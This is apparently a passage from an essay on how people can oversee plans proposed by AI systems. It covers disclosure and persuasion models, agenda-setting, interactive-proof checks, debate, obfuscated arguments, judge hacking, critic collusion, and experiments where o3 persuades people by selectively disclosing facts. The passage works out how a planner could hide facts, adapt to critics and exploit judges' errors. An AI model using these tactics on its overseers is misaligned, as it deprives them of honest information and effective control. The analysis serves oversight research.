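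Limited attention is a problem even when the council knows exactly which facts exist. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only k of the N facts about a product, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the k most favourable. A council that will read only five of a planner's twenty findings can therefore expect the five most favourable. It can infer that each of the other fifteen is no more favourable than the least favourable of those five, but not how unfavourable they are. A length limit makes a document easier to read, but it also lets the planner choose what to cut unless the council specifies the facts it wants.

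Grossman suggested that sellers who cannot prove quality can instead offer a warranty against some failure that everyone can observe. Buyers will distrust any seller who offers less than full cover. The council could require the company that supplies the planner to pay whatever it costs to keep the water drinkable, and it could do this without knowing anything about arsenic. But the company would have to be able to pay, and the warranty would have to last beyond the tenth year, when the treatment becomes necessary.

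### Controlling the alternatives

A planner can also exploit an approver who has all the facts. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official, the "setter", who proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, a fallback budget fixed by law takes effect. The setter wants the largest possible budget and knows the voters' preferences.

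Suppose a single approver would ideally spend 50, the status quo is 20, and the approver dislikes overspending and underspending equally. A budget of 80 is as good as the status quo, because both are 30 away from the ideal. If an indifferent approver says yes, as Romer and Rosenthal assume, any proposal from 20 to 80 passes. A planner that wants as much spending as possible therefore proposes 80. The approver would much prefer 50 but can't choose it, because the planner didn't propose it. As with the wells test, the approver ends up no better off than without a planner.

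The highest budget that can pass is twice the approver's ideal of 50, minus the status quo. A status quo of 40 lowers this limit to 60, and a status quo of 0 raises it to 100. If the status quo is 50 or more, no larger budget can pass. These figures assume that the approver dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If overspending bothered the approver twice as much, the limit with a status quo of 20 would be 65 instead of 80. Romer and Rosenthal assume only that each voter has one ideal budget and likes budgets less the further they are from it in either direction. That is enough for their main result, that a worse status quo never reduces the budget a setter can get passed and often increases it.

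Romer and Rosenthal illustrated their theory with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on the new one, although in a standard cost-benefit analysis the best size for a new bridge does not depend on the state of the old one. They also warned that "zero-base" budgeting, in which programmes must justify their whole budget from nothing, could strengthen the agencies it is supposed to restrain, because legislators who could not tolerate losing a programme would have to accept a generous version of it. They proposed Oregon's school-budget referendums as a test of their theory.

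An approver of AI plans is in a similar position if rejecting a plan means doing nothing. A council whose reservoir is running dry has little power to refuse. It would have more if it had an adequate fallback, such as modest mains repairs, or if a rival planner could offer 50. It could also send the proposal back and ask for a smaller one, though the model excludes this by allowing only one vote. But the setter can hold out too, and each dry summer makes delay more harmful to the council.

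In the model, the setter cannot change the status quo, but an AI planner that describes the consequences of doing nothing may be able to change what the approver believes about it. An approver who wrongly thought the status quo was 10 would accept any plan up to 90. A plan at 90 is 40 away from the approver's ideal, while the real status quo is only 30 away, so the approver would have been better off rejecting the plan.

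### Questioning the planner

Approvers can also ask questions. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses what questioning can guarantee when the AI system knows far more than the person. It adapts the interactive proof, an idea from computer science in which a powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier by answering questions whose answers the verifier can check. In the paper's version, the verifier is a person with limited time who sometimes makes mistakes.

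The claim stays fixed during the review. In the main example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no clashes, and the organiser checks individual requirements against the original records. The organiser rejects the claim if any check fails or if time runs out before enough checks pass. Otherwise, the organiser accepts it.

Suppose a check passes a false claim with probability at most q when the person performs it correctly, and the person performs it correctly with probability at least c. A false claim then fails the check with probability at least c(1 − q). If these limits hold for every check, a false claim passes all n checks with probability at most (1 − c(1 − q))<sup>n</sup>. The person chooses n so that this is below some target, such as 5%. The guarantee holds however the AI system adapts its answers, even if it is dishonest.

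A true claim must pass the same checks. If the AI system gives an adequate answer each time, the probability that the person accepts a true claim is at least c<sup>n</sup>. Extra checks therefore protect against false claims but also give the person more chances to reject a true one. The table applies these formulas to a 5% target.

| Chance that a correct check passes a false claim (q) | Chance that the person checks correctly (c) | Checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
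|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 5 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 6 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 29 | 75% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 302 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 332 | almost 0% |

The last row describes a schedule with 100 requirements, one of which may be violated. The organiser checks a random requirement each time. If the organiser picks at random only a fifth of the time and otherwise follows up on the AI system's answers, the number of checks rises to 1,663, and it would be quicker to go through all 100 requirements once. The follow-up questions may well be useful, but they add nothing to the guarantee, because the AI system could be steering them towards entries that are fine.

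Some tasks have much stronger checks. A random test for the product of two large matrices catches a wrong answer at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a person running five such tests would accept a wrong answer at most 3.3% of the time, compared with up to 6.2% for a person who redid the whole multiplication. They assumed the human error rates, and nobody has yet tested whether people can perform the proposed checks reliably.

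Presentation affects the guarantee through c. The limit must hold against every possible AI system, including one that gives accurate answers in a form that makes them harder to check. An average success rate from a study with a cooperative system would not establish that it does. The organiser must also write the complete list of requirements before the questioning starts. This prevents the AI system from influencing what gets checked, but a council that had not thought of arsenic would leave it off the list. The claim must also be definitely true or false, and "the wells are the best use of £40 million" may be neither.

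Questioning without such prescribed checks has no guarantee, and simulations gave mixed results. Zhang and colleagues had one AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, question another that was instructed to defend wrong answers to science questions. Haiku accepted 6% of the wrong answers, or 9% when the defender was also told that it faced a smaller model. On a harder exam, where the other model was trying to answer correctly, Haiku accepted 32% of that model's wrong initial answers and only 25% of its right ones.

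### Wording when the facts are known

Framing has no effect on a perfect reasoner. Milgrom observes that, without further assumptions, the form of a signal doesn't affect what it can convey. A council in these models would respond the same way whether it was told that the wells meet demand in nineteen summers out of twenty or that they fall short in one out of twenty. The models therefore cannot predict how much wording influences people who already have the facts. Zhang and colleagues' model can include wording that leads someone to perform a check badly, but not wording that makes a plan more attractive after every check has been performed well.

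The models also assume that the approver understands the planner's motives. A council that mistook the planner for a neutral adviser might treat passing any test as proof that a plan is sound. The planner could then propose a test that every plan passes and always win approval.

When the approver reasons perfectly, this limits both the planner's success and the harm it can do. In the wells example, the council was no worse off with the planner's test than without it. A reassuring description of the plan could remove that protection. Suppose it leads the council to approve when it estimates a 0.4 probability that the plan is sound, although unsound plans are as harmful as before. The planner can now propose a test that passes every sound plan and 9/14 of unsound ones. Out of 100 plans, the council approves 75, of which 45 are unsound. It decides correctly only 55% of the time, compared with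 70% if it had ignored the planner and rejected everything.

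## Formal models of rival planners and critics

In Drexler's open agency model, rival planners and critics can contradict a planner's account. Whether they reveal what the planner hides depends on what they want, know and can prove.

### When a rival fills in what a planner leaves out

Suppose the wells planner again leaves out the cost of treating the water for arsenic, but now a rival planner proposes repairing the mains. If the rival has the same water samples, it will publish them, because they make the wells look much more expensive. If the samples had been clean, the first planner would have published them. Either way, one of the planners gains by telling the council, so the council learns the results without having to infer anything from silence, even if it has never heard of arsenic.

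According to *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026), Milgrom and Roberts showed in 1986 that competition can promote disclosure, and Li and Rong showed in 2023 that opposed preferences can lead to full disclosure. The arsenic example depends on three conditions: the planners want opposite decisions, they have the same facts, and the council can check what they publish.

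If the council couldn't check the mains planner's claims, that planner would allege arsenic whether or not there was any, and the council would learn nothing from the allegation. If only the wells planner had samples, its rival would have no results to publish but could still mention that groundwater sometimes contains arsenic. The council could then demand the test results and treat a refusal as a sign of arsenic. A rival with general knowledge and no data can therefore restore some of the pressure to disclose.

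Competition also works when planners choose which tests to run. In the persuasion model, a planner acting alone picks a test that raises the council's estimate from 0.3 to exactly the 0.5 it needs to approve. A rival that wants the plan rejected could then add a test that confirms 2% of sound plans and is otherwise inconclusive. An inconclusive result, which occurs 99% of the time, lowers the council's estimate to 0.49/0.99, or just under 0.495, so the council rejects the plan.

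The planner could answer with another test, and so on. While any doubt remains, the losing side gains by adding evidence that might change the decision. The only stable outcome is that the council learns the truth, approves the 30 sound plans out of every 100 and rejects the other 70. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) proves that when the persuaders' interests are exactly opposed, full revelation is always an equilibrium. It also notes that competition reduces disclosure in some models of other settings.

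This argument requires that each side can add any further evidence on its own. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) call such an environment "Blackwell-connected", as *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) explains. The condition fails if a rival cannot get permission to drill on the site. The council must also look at everyone's results. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) finds that Gentzkow and Kamenica's model contrasts starkly with one where the decision-maker receives only one sender's result.

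Limiting the number of plans that can be approved may also help. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* describes a model by Boleslavsky and Cotton (2018) in which two proposers reveal more when the decision-maker can accept only one project than when it can accept both. In many cases, the better information is worth more to the decision-maker than the option of accepting both.

### Facts that hurt every planner

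Suppose the wells and the pipeline are the only two proposals, and both rest on a forecast that demand for water will grow by a fifth. Both planners know that demand is actually flat, so the town needs neither. Each planner has an even chance of winning if the town believes the forecast, but both lose if either reveals that it is wrong. They will therefore argue about pumping costs and drilling risks, and neither will challenge the forecast.

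These planners compete over which scheme the council builds, but they all gain if it builds something, even if they do not cooperate or care about each other's success. The council needs a participant that gains from exposing the forecast, such as the mains planner or a critic rewarded for finding faults in any plan, because otherwise nobody has a reason to argue for doing nothing.

Competition restrains the size of budgets more easily. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, a single planner could get a budget of 80 from an approver whose ideal was 50. If two planners each want their own plan chosen, one can beat a proposal of 80 by offering 79, and they keep undercutting each other until one offers 50. If both planners want to maximize total spending, regardless of who gets the money, neither undercuts the other and both propose 80.

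*Collective Sampling* (Zhou, 2023) gives a more general version of the point. Several senders release public evidence about a yes-or-no question until all of them agree to stop. Adding senders, or making their preferences less aligned, reveals more information because any sender who expects to gain from more evidence can keep the process going.

### How much a critic improves approvals

Suppose a critic joins the council's review in the persuasion model. Of every 100 plans, 30 are sound, and the planner's best test passes all of these and 30 of the 70 unsound ones. The critic exposes 60% of unsound plans, whether or not they would pass the test, and never faults a sound plan.

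The critic exposes 18 of the 30 unsound plans that would otherwise pass, leaving 12. The council now approves 42 plans, so the unsound share of approvals falls from 50% to about 29% (12/42).

But the planner can now relax its test, because a plan that passes and survives the critic is sound with probability 30/42, or 0.71, and the council requires only 0.5. If the test passes every plan, the critic exposes 42 of the 70 unsound plans and 28 survive. The council then sees 58 plans, of which 30 are sound, so it still approves them all. About 48% of the approved plans (28/58) are unsound, and the planner wins almost as many approvals as the 60 it won with no critic.

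If the test passes a fraction x of unsound plans and the critic exposes a fraction d of those, then 70x(1 − d) unsound plans survive. The council approves as long as this is no more than 30. When d is below 4/7, or about 57%, the planner can choose x so that exactly 30 survive, and the critic has no effect on the quality of approvals. Above that rate, fewer than 30 survive even if the test passes every unsound plan.

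| Unsound plans the critic exposes | Unsound share of approvals if the planner does not adapt | Unsound share if it adapts | Correct decisions per 100 plans if it adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 70 |
| 40% | 38% | 50% | 70 |
| 60% | 29% | 48% | 72 |
| 80% | 17% | 32% | 86 |
| 90% | 9% | 19% | 93 |
| 99% | 1% | 2% | 99 |

A trial that adds a critic to a planner's existing plans would measure the results in the second column of the table, but over time the council would get those in the third. This can happen without the planner intending it. If its developers train it on approvals while the critic is in place, the training will favour whatever tests the critic lets through.

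The calculation assumes that the council knows how often the critic succeeds, believes every fault it reports, and takes its success rate into account when judging a plan that survives. It also assumes the planner cannot predict which faults the critic will miss. A planner that could build its unsound plans around the critic's weaknesses would lower the exposure rate, and a small drop from 60% would make the critic useless.

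False alarms also make a critic less useful. If the same critic wrongly condemned 10% of sound plans, 27 sound plans would remain, and the planner could adjust its test so that 27 unsound plans remained too. Half of the approved plans would again be unsound, and the council would decide correctly 70 times out of 100, the same as with no critic.

### Debate

In the models described so far, the critic speaks last. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes letting the exchange continue. Two AI systems each answer a question, possibly with the same answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and one wins exactly what the other loses.

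Their example is a choice between two holiday plans. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears only the line of argument that the two debaters consider decisive, which leaves out most of what there is to know about Alaska or Bali.

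Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They consider this an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. If the claim is true, a system trained on the game should learn to open with an answer it can defend, and people could later use its answers without holding a debate each time.

A result from complexity theory suggests how much a weak judge could gain from a debate between two AI systems. Suppose the judge can do only calculations that take polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. A judge who checks one system's worked solution can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. Each further reply lets the judge settle harder problems. If both systems play perfectly over a polynomial number of turns, the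 judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Suppose a planner states the total of a budget with 1,024 items, and its rival says the total is wrong. The planner then states the total of each half, and the rival picks a half whose total it says is wrong. They repeat this with the chosen half, and after ten rounds they disagree about one item. In each round, the judge checks that the two new totals add up to the disputed one, and at the end it checks one price. If the planner's original total was false, at least one of the two new totals must be false in every round, so a rival that knows the true figures always wins.

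The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no errors in the steps it checks. The judge must also be able to check the last fact in the debate. Irving and colleagues note that debating how a coin landed is useless if the coin is never revealed, and the council is in the same position if a planner withholds its borehole data. The debaters must be closely matched, because a much stronger planner might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute.

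### Arguments too complicated to refute

The halving method works only if the challenger knows which half is wrong. Barnes and Christiano (2020) described how a dishonest debater can exploit this with an "obfuscated argument", which splits an easy question into parts so hard that nobody can find the false one.

Their example concerns a very large number that is the product of two primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime, but Alice claims that it is. She divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and asserts that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these assertions is false, but to find it he would have to factor the number, which is so hard that common encryption systems rely on the difficulty. He has to guess which assertion is false, so Alice will probably win.

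A cost estimate can have the same structure. Suppose the wells budget combines 1,000 assumptions about prices, rock and labour. A rival sees that similar towns paid twice as much, so it knows the total is too low, but it cannot tell which assumption is wrong. If the council requires it to name one, it has a one in 1,000 chance of being right. The council could instead reject any plan that a critic considers suspicious overall, but it would then also reject honest plans of the same complexity.

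One response is to require debaters to write out a complete argument that humans could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a protocol with this requirement, in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing time is limited. However, the requirement removes much of what made debate attractive for large plans.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the challenger's task instead. A prover splits its claim into subclaims, and an estimator states how likely each one is to be true. The prover then chooses a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. At the end, a human judges a claim small enough to check. The prover's reward increases with the size of the estimator's error, but only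 if the prover named the direction of the error correctly.

The estimator can therefore express uncertainty about where the fault is. Suppose the 1,000 assumptions form ten groups, each with ten subgroups of ten, and exactly one assumption is wrong. The estimator gives the budget as a whole a low probability and each group a 90% chance of being right. Whichever group the prover picks is probably right, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. After another round it is off by at most 0.01. The prover cannot find a badly wrong probability, because it can't locate the fault either.

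To win, an honest prover must know the correct answers to all the subclaims, and its argument must be stable, which means that small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the whole. The paper defines this as follows: if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. The paper gives the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. Overturning a quarter of the favourable studies would remove the majority, so ρ is 4. But if a claim holds only when all ten of its parts do, a 10% chance that each part is wrong could make the claim certain to fail, so ρ is 10.

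An honest prover can expect to earn at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, where d is the number of levels in the debate. With three levels, this minimum is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. The protocol rejects arguments that are less stable than its designers allow for, even if they are correct. That would count against a water scheme in which the pumps, pipes and treatment works must all perform as planned. A scheme with spare capacity would do better, and this preference may be desirable for a water supply.

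The estimator does not need stability to beat a dishonest prover, but it wins only on average over many questions, so the prover might still mislead the council about any particular plan. The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover, and the bound includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup> for q subclaims, which is about a billion for q = 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good enough estimator exists, but their construction uses the true answers, so training would have to find one some other way. In July 2026 they corrected an error in an earlier version's definition of stability.

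### Judges whose mistakes are predictable

Debate relies on the judge at the last step. If judges made only random errors, one could ask several of them, or ask again. Systematic errors are worse because a debater can learn where they are. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input among the things debate still needs, along with a solution to obfuscated arguments and guarantees that training explores enough strategies. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

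Suppose judges are wrong about 1% of questions. If a debate ends on a random question, they will be wrong 1% of the time. But if a dishonest debater can lead the debate to any of 100 questions, and the judges' errors are scattered at random, the chance that they are wrong about at least one of those questions is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. A debater that knows which question the judges get wrong can end the debate there.

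UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) suggests handicapping the honest side of a debate. One debater argues for a claim, and its opponent may replace the judge's answers on a small fraction ε of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the first can win only with an argument that survives any set of errors of that size.

It is hard to say what ε is a fraction of. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, but a debate can lead them to strange questions that all fall within that 1%. One commenter raised the opposite problem, that the questions relevant to any one dispute are such a small fraction of all questions that the opponent could replace every answer that matters and so defeat any argument. For example, all the questions the council will ever be asked about its reservoir make up far less than 1% of the questions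 people are asked in general. When asked how to choose ε, UK AISI suggested checking a sample of answers with larger and more expert teams, or raising ε until the system stops being useful and then lowering it a little.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) analyse judge hacking, which means winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the analysis shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and Voudouris and colleagues argue that diverse juries might reduce this risk. They also argue that a protocol should be evaluated by the worst claims an adversary can reach, because good average performance is not enough. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) predicts that debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers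 restrict the debaters.

The case for juries goes back to 1785, when Condorcet proved the first and simplest jury theorem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022) describes the standard setting, in which judges err independently and a judge counts as competent if right more than half the time. If each judge is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three judges and 87% with seven.

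A debater that can choose the question will look for one that judges are likely to get wrong. If each judge has only a 30% chance of being right, a majority of seven is right just 13% of the time, and adding more such judges lowers that figure. Replacing three of the seven with judges from a different background, who each have a 90% chance of being right, raises it to 64%. Diversity helps because the two groups make different mistakes, so a debater would have to find a question that fools both.

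*RoPoLL*, a study of panels of AI judges, shows that a single corrupted judge can bias a panel's ordinary average score without limit, while a more robust method of averaging tolerates corruption of up to half the panel.

Manipulation that fools every judge at once is harder to deal with. *When Consensus Acquits* points out that standard jury models leave out the possibility that someone has captured all the judges, and studies a rule associated with the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, under which a unanimous vote to convict leads to acquittal. Similar reasoning could apply to plans. Suppose seven judges are each right 70% of the time, 30% of plans are sound, and one plan in ten, sound or not, is presented so persuasively that every judge approves it. A plan approved by five votes to two is then sound about 84% of the time, while a plan approved unanimously is sound only about 43% of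 the time. Honest judges who err independently seldom all agree, so most unanimous approvals result from the persuasive presentation.

### Collusion and shared blind spots

Rivals and critics are no use if they cooperate with the planner. Drexler expects their opposing roles to prevent this, and his design also calls for diverse, independent systems, each with a bounded task.

A commenter who cited Drexler's earlier post on avoiding collusion described how this might work. Ten or twenty systems that share little background and have not interacted before examine the same plan. A system that joins a deception risks being exposed if any other system tells the truth. Suppose each of fifteen systems has a 10% chance of reporting a fault that the planner is trying to hide. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9<sup>15</sup>, or 79%.

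Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but concluded that the two could then agree on statements that sound consistent but are false. A critic's reward should therefore never depend on the planner's success. Gentzkow and Kamenica's models, in which competing senders reveal more than colluding ones, support the same conclusion.

If the fifteen systems are all copies of one model and always decide alike, the chance that any of them reports the fault is only 10%. Even without collusion, systems trained on similar data may all overlook arsenic because none has learned to look for it, and rewarding a critic for finding faults doesn't help if it cannot recognise them.

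The same problem limits the value of adding critics. If two critics each expose 60% of unsound plans and their misses are independent, together they would expose 84%, and the unsound share of approvals would be about 27% even after the planner adapted. If the second critic misses exactly the same plans as the first, the share stays at 48%.

Evidence from AI judges suggests that overlapping errors are common. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how often judges on the same panel made the same errors, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means they always err together. On one benchmark, panels using a single family of models scored between 0.66 and 0.97. Panels that mixed families still did worse than independent judges would have. These judges were comparing answers, and the errors of critics that search for faults in long plans might overlap more or less.

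*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post, gives a formula for how much correlated errors reduce the value of multiple judges. If n judges have error correlation r, they are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Seven judges with a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.3 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.01, no number of judges is worth more than 100. According to the post, checking judges one at a time cannot reveal the correlation, because each may have an ordinary error rate.

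Debate needs equally capable opponents, and Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both sides. The opponents are then likely to share the same blind spots. Drexler proposes diverse systems instead, but these may differ in ability, so the strongest can mislead the rest. Using different models of similar strength would be a reasonable compromise if their errors differed enough.

### From facts to plans

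Most of this theory assumes that a claim is true or false. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether debate's central assumption holds beyond statements that people can easily check. Experiments have not settled this, partly because researchers need questions with known answers to measure accuracy, as Carro and colleagues explain.

Much of a plan consists of factual claims, and opposition should help with those. Two planners can argue about whether the water contains arsenic or whether the budget adds up, and a council can check. Forecasts are harder to check because the events haven't happened yet, but debaters can still dispute the evidence behind them.

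The council must also weigh many considerations together, while a debate follows a single line of argument. A judge who hears only about arsenic may give it too much weight compared with cost or reliability. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise the evidence and let the other challenge any part of it. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine simply, such as by addition, but are unsure about other cases.

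A different problem arises when the judges have different values. In the holiday example, two rounds are enough to find the best destination if the judge can rank any pair, because Bob can defeat any worse choice by naming a better one. A council may not have a consistent ranking. Suppose one member prefers the wells, then the mains, then the pipeline. A second prefers the mains, then the pipeline, then the wells, and a third prefers the pipeline, then the wells, then the mains. By two votes to one, the wells beat the mains, the mains beat the pipeline, and the pipeline beats the wells. Whichever plan Alice names, Bob can name one that beats it, even though each member's ranking is consistent and nobody has said anything false.

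The models of judge error also do not apply directly, because Condorcet's theorem and the limit ε both concern wrong answers, and there may be none when members disagree only about how much a reliable supply is worth.

Debaters can sometimes separate the two kinds of question. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it, for example by showing that two options are too different to compare with confidence. A planner could similarly show the council where the decision depends on the council's priorities. With treatment, the wells cost £15 million more than the mains repair. Suppose both planners agree that the wells would leave the town short of water in one summer out of twenty, and the repaired mains in three. Over thirty years, the wells would prevent three shortages, at £5 million each. The planners can debate every number in that calculation,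 but only the council can decide whether preventing a shortage is worth £5 million.

The planners can still influence its answer. The wells planner could describe the same £15 million as £12.50 a year for each of the town's 40,000 residents. Its rival can put the two figures side by side but cannot refute either, because both are correct.

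## Experiments in which an AI system presents options to people

Formal models cannot show how much the wording of a plan would influence a real council, but psychologists have studied framing with human participants for decades. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people and asked participants to choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble with the same average result. Among participants told that the certain programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it, compared with 22% of those told that 400 people would die under it.

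The typical effect is smaller. In *A Meta-Analytic Re-Appraisal of the Framing Effect*, Steiger and Kühberger (2018) reanalysed many experiments of this kind and estimated an effect of 0.52 standard deviations after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. If people would otherwise split evenly, that means about 60% choose the safe option under one description and 40% under the other. Their method uses only statistically significant results, so it may overstate the average when effects vary between experiments, as they do here.

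An extra option can also change how people choose between the existing ones. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) showed that people choose an option more often when a decoy is added that is clearly worse than that option but not clearly worse than its competitor. A decoy for the £25 million wells might be a £27 million well field that yields less water than the wells but is still cheaper than the £38 million pipeline. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) found that decoys worked when numbers described the options, but mostly failed when people saw pictures or tried the products. Plans often reach a council as tables of numbers, the format in which decoys seem to work best.

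In one group of these experiments, everyone read the same fixed text. An AI planner can also reply to objections and choose facts to suit a particular approver.

### Choosing which true facts to mention

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, studied selective detail with a game called MindGames. One player, the persuader, tries to get another, the target, to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine of these effects, but the target does not know four of them.

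At the start of every game, the target prefers a proposal that the persuader does not want. Learning two of the four missing facts would make the target prefer the persuader's proposal, but learning all four would make it choose the remaining proposal, which the persuader does not want either. To win, the persuader therefore has to reveal some of the missing facts and withhold the rest.

In the paper's example, the persuader wants proposal A and the target initially prefers C. The persuader says that A will speed up development, which the target likes, and that C will make the models less safe, which the target dislikes. Both statements are true, and the target switches to A. If the persuader had added that B would speed up development and also raise public trust, the target would have chosen B.

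The town's water plans could have the same structure. Suppose the council gives a plan one point for each improvement, subtracts one for each drawback, and counts anything it does not know as zero.

| Plan | Reliability | Running costs | Water pressure | Score at first | Score after two disclosures | Score with all nine facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells | +1 (unknown to the council) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
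| Pipeline | +1 | −1 (unknown) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mains repair | +1 (unknown) | 0 | +1 (unknown) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The council starts out preferring the pipeline. If the wells planner mentions only that wells are reliable and that pumping makes the pipeline expensive to run, the council chooses the wells. If it knew all nine facts, it would repair the mains instead. The council still gains from hearing the planner, because the wells are better than the pipeline. In a study that compared the council's choices before and after the conversation, the planner would therefore appear helpful. The loss would show up only in a comparison with the choice the council would make with full information.

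In the first experiment, the target was a simple program that Moore and colleagues call a naively rational bot. It accepts every disclosure as true, answers questions truthfully, never volunteers information, and chooses whichever proposal scores highest on the facts it has. Unlike the sceptical buyers in models of disclosure, it infers nothing from what the persuader leaves out. The persuader could see the bot's information and preferences in half the games and had to ask about them in the rest.

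OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model since surpassed by newer ones, won 65% of games when it could see the bot's knowledge and values, but only 6% when it could not. People won 22% and 29% in the same two conditions, respectively. A persuader that disclosed facts at random would win at most 7.5% of games. The human results come from the team's previous paper, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), in which an older model, o1-preview, won 78% of games when it could see the bot's knowledge and values.

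o3 lost the harder games partly by talking too much. It averaged 5.3 disclosures per game to people's 2.5, and asked fewer questions about what the bot knew or wanted. Since the bot moves on to the third proposal once it has heard everything, a persuader that shares facts indiscriminately defeats itself. The bot may also have been unusually hard on o3, because it offered none of the hints that people drop in ordinary conversation.

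A planner writing for a town would probably be closer to the easier condition, because the council's prompt states its priorities and its minutes record much of what the councillors know. In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) raise a similar concern about explanations that match a user's own decision criteria. Developers personalise explanations to make advice more useful and trustworthy. The match can also steer the user's decision, especially if the explanation is plausible but inaccurate.

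### When the target is a person

In the second experiment, human participants took the bot's place. The researchers assigned each target a set of values and paid them $1 for every game in which they made the best choice according to those values. Persuaders also earned $1 for each success. In the third experiment, targets used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey.

| Target | Could the persuader see the target's knowledge and values? | o3's success | People's success | Games (o3, people) |
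|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Yes | 65% | 22% | about 200 each |
| Bot | No | 6% | 29% | about 200 each |
| People with assigned values | Yes | 66% | 35% | 35, 62 |
| People with assigned values | No | 51% | 34% | 43, 44 |
| People with their own values | Yes | 94% | 54% | 18, 48 |
| People with their own values | No | 43% | 37% | 23, 57 |

o3 beat human persuaders clearly in both experiments when it could see the target's knowledge and values. When it could not, it did far better against people than it had against the bot, but its lead over human persuaders (51% to 34%, and 43% to 37%) was small enough to be chance. The 94% represents 17 wins in 18 games.

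The samples are small because the researchers discarded most of their games. In the second experiment, they excluded 47 of 413 games because nobody finished them and another 182 because the target's initial choice did not match the assigned values, leaving 184. In the third, they excluded 52 unfinished games and 224 mismatches out of 422, leaving 146. Excluding mismatches makes sense for a test of reasoning, because a persuader cannot plan around a target who has misread the game. It is less suited to predicting how councils behave, since real approvers also misread documents. In the third experiment, o3's lead when it could see the targets' answers remained under a looser exclusion rule, but some of the other results did not.

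Selective disclosure explains little of this success, so something besides the facts changed people's minds. Moore and colleagues worked out what the bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts as each human target. In the second experiment, o3's disclosures would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of the games where o3 could not see the target's values, and in 17% of the games where it could.

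Part of the explanation is harmless. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot stuck with its first choice, while people could go along with the persuader without apparently losing anything. People made the same choice as the bot would have in 61% of games and an equally good one in another 20%. In the remaining 19%, they chose a proposal that was better for them than the bot's choice. Still, the average bonus for targets was only nine cents, which suggests that they seldom chose the best proposal.

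In the third experiment, persuaders could also change what people cared about. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. A planner could similarly tell councillors that they worry too much about dry summers, and this would not show up in a list of missing facts.

o3 did this without learning much about the people it was persuading. In the second experiment, when it could not see their values, it asked an average of only 0.4 questions per game about what they knew or wanted. Targets volunteered some of this information, and they tolerated the flood of facts that had made the bot switch to the third proposal. A planner may therefore not need a detailed psychological model of its approvers to influence them.

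### Advisers with a hidden aim

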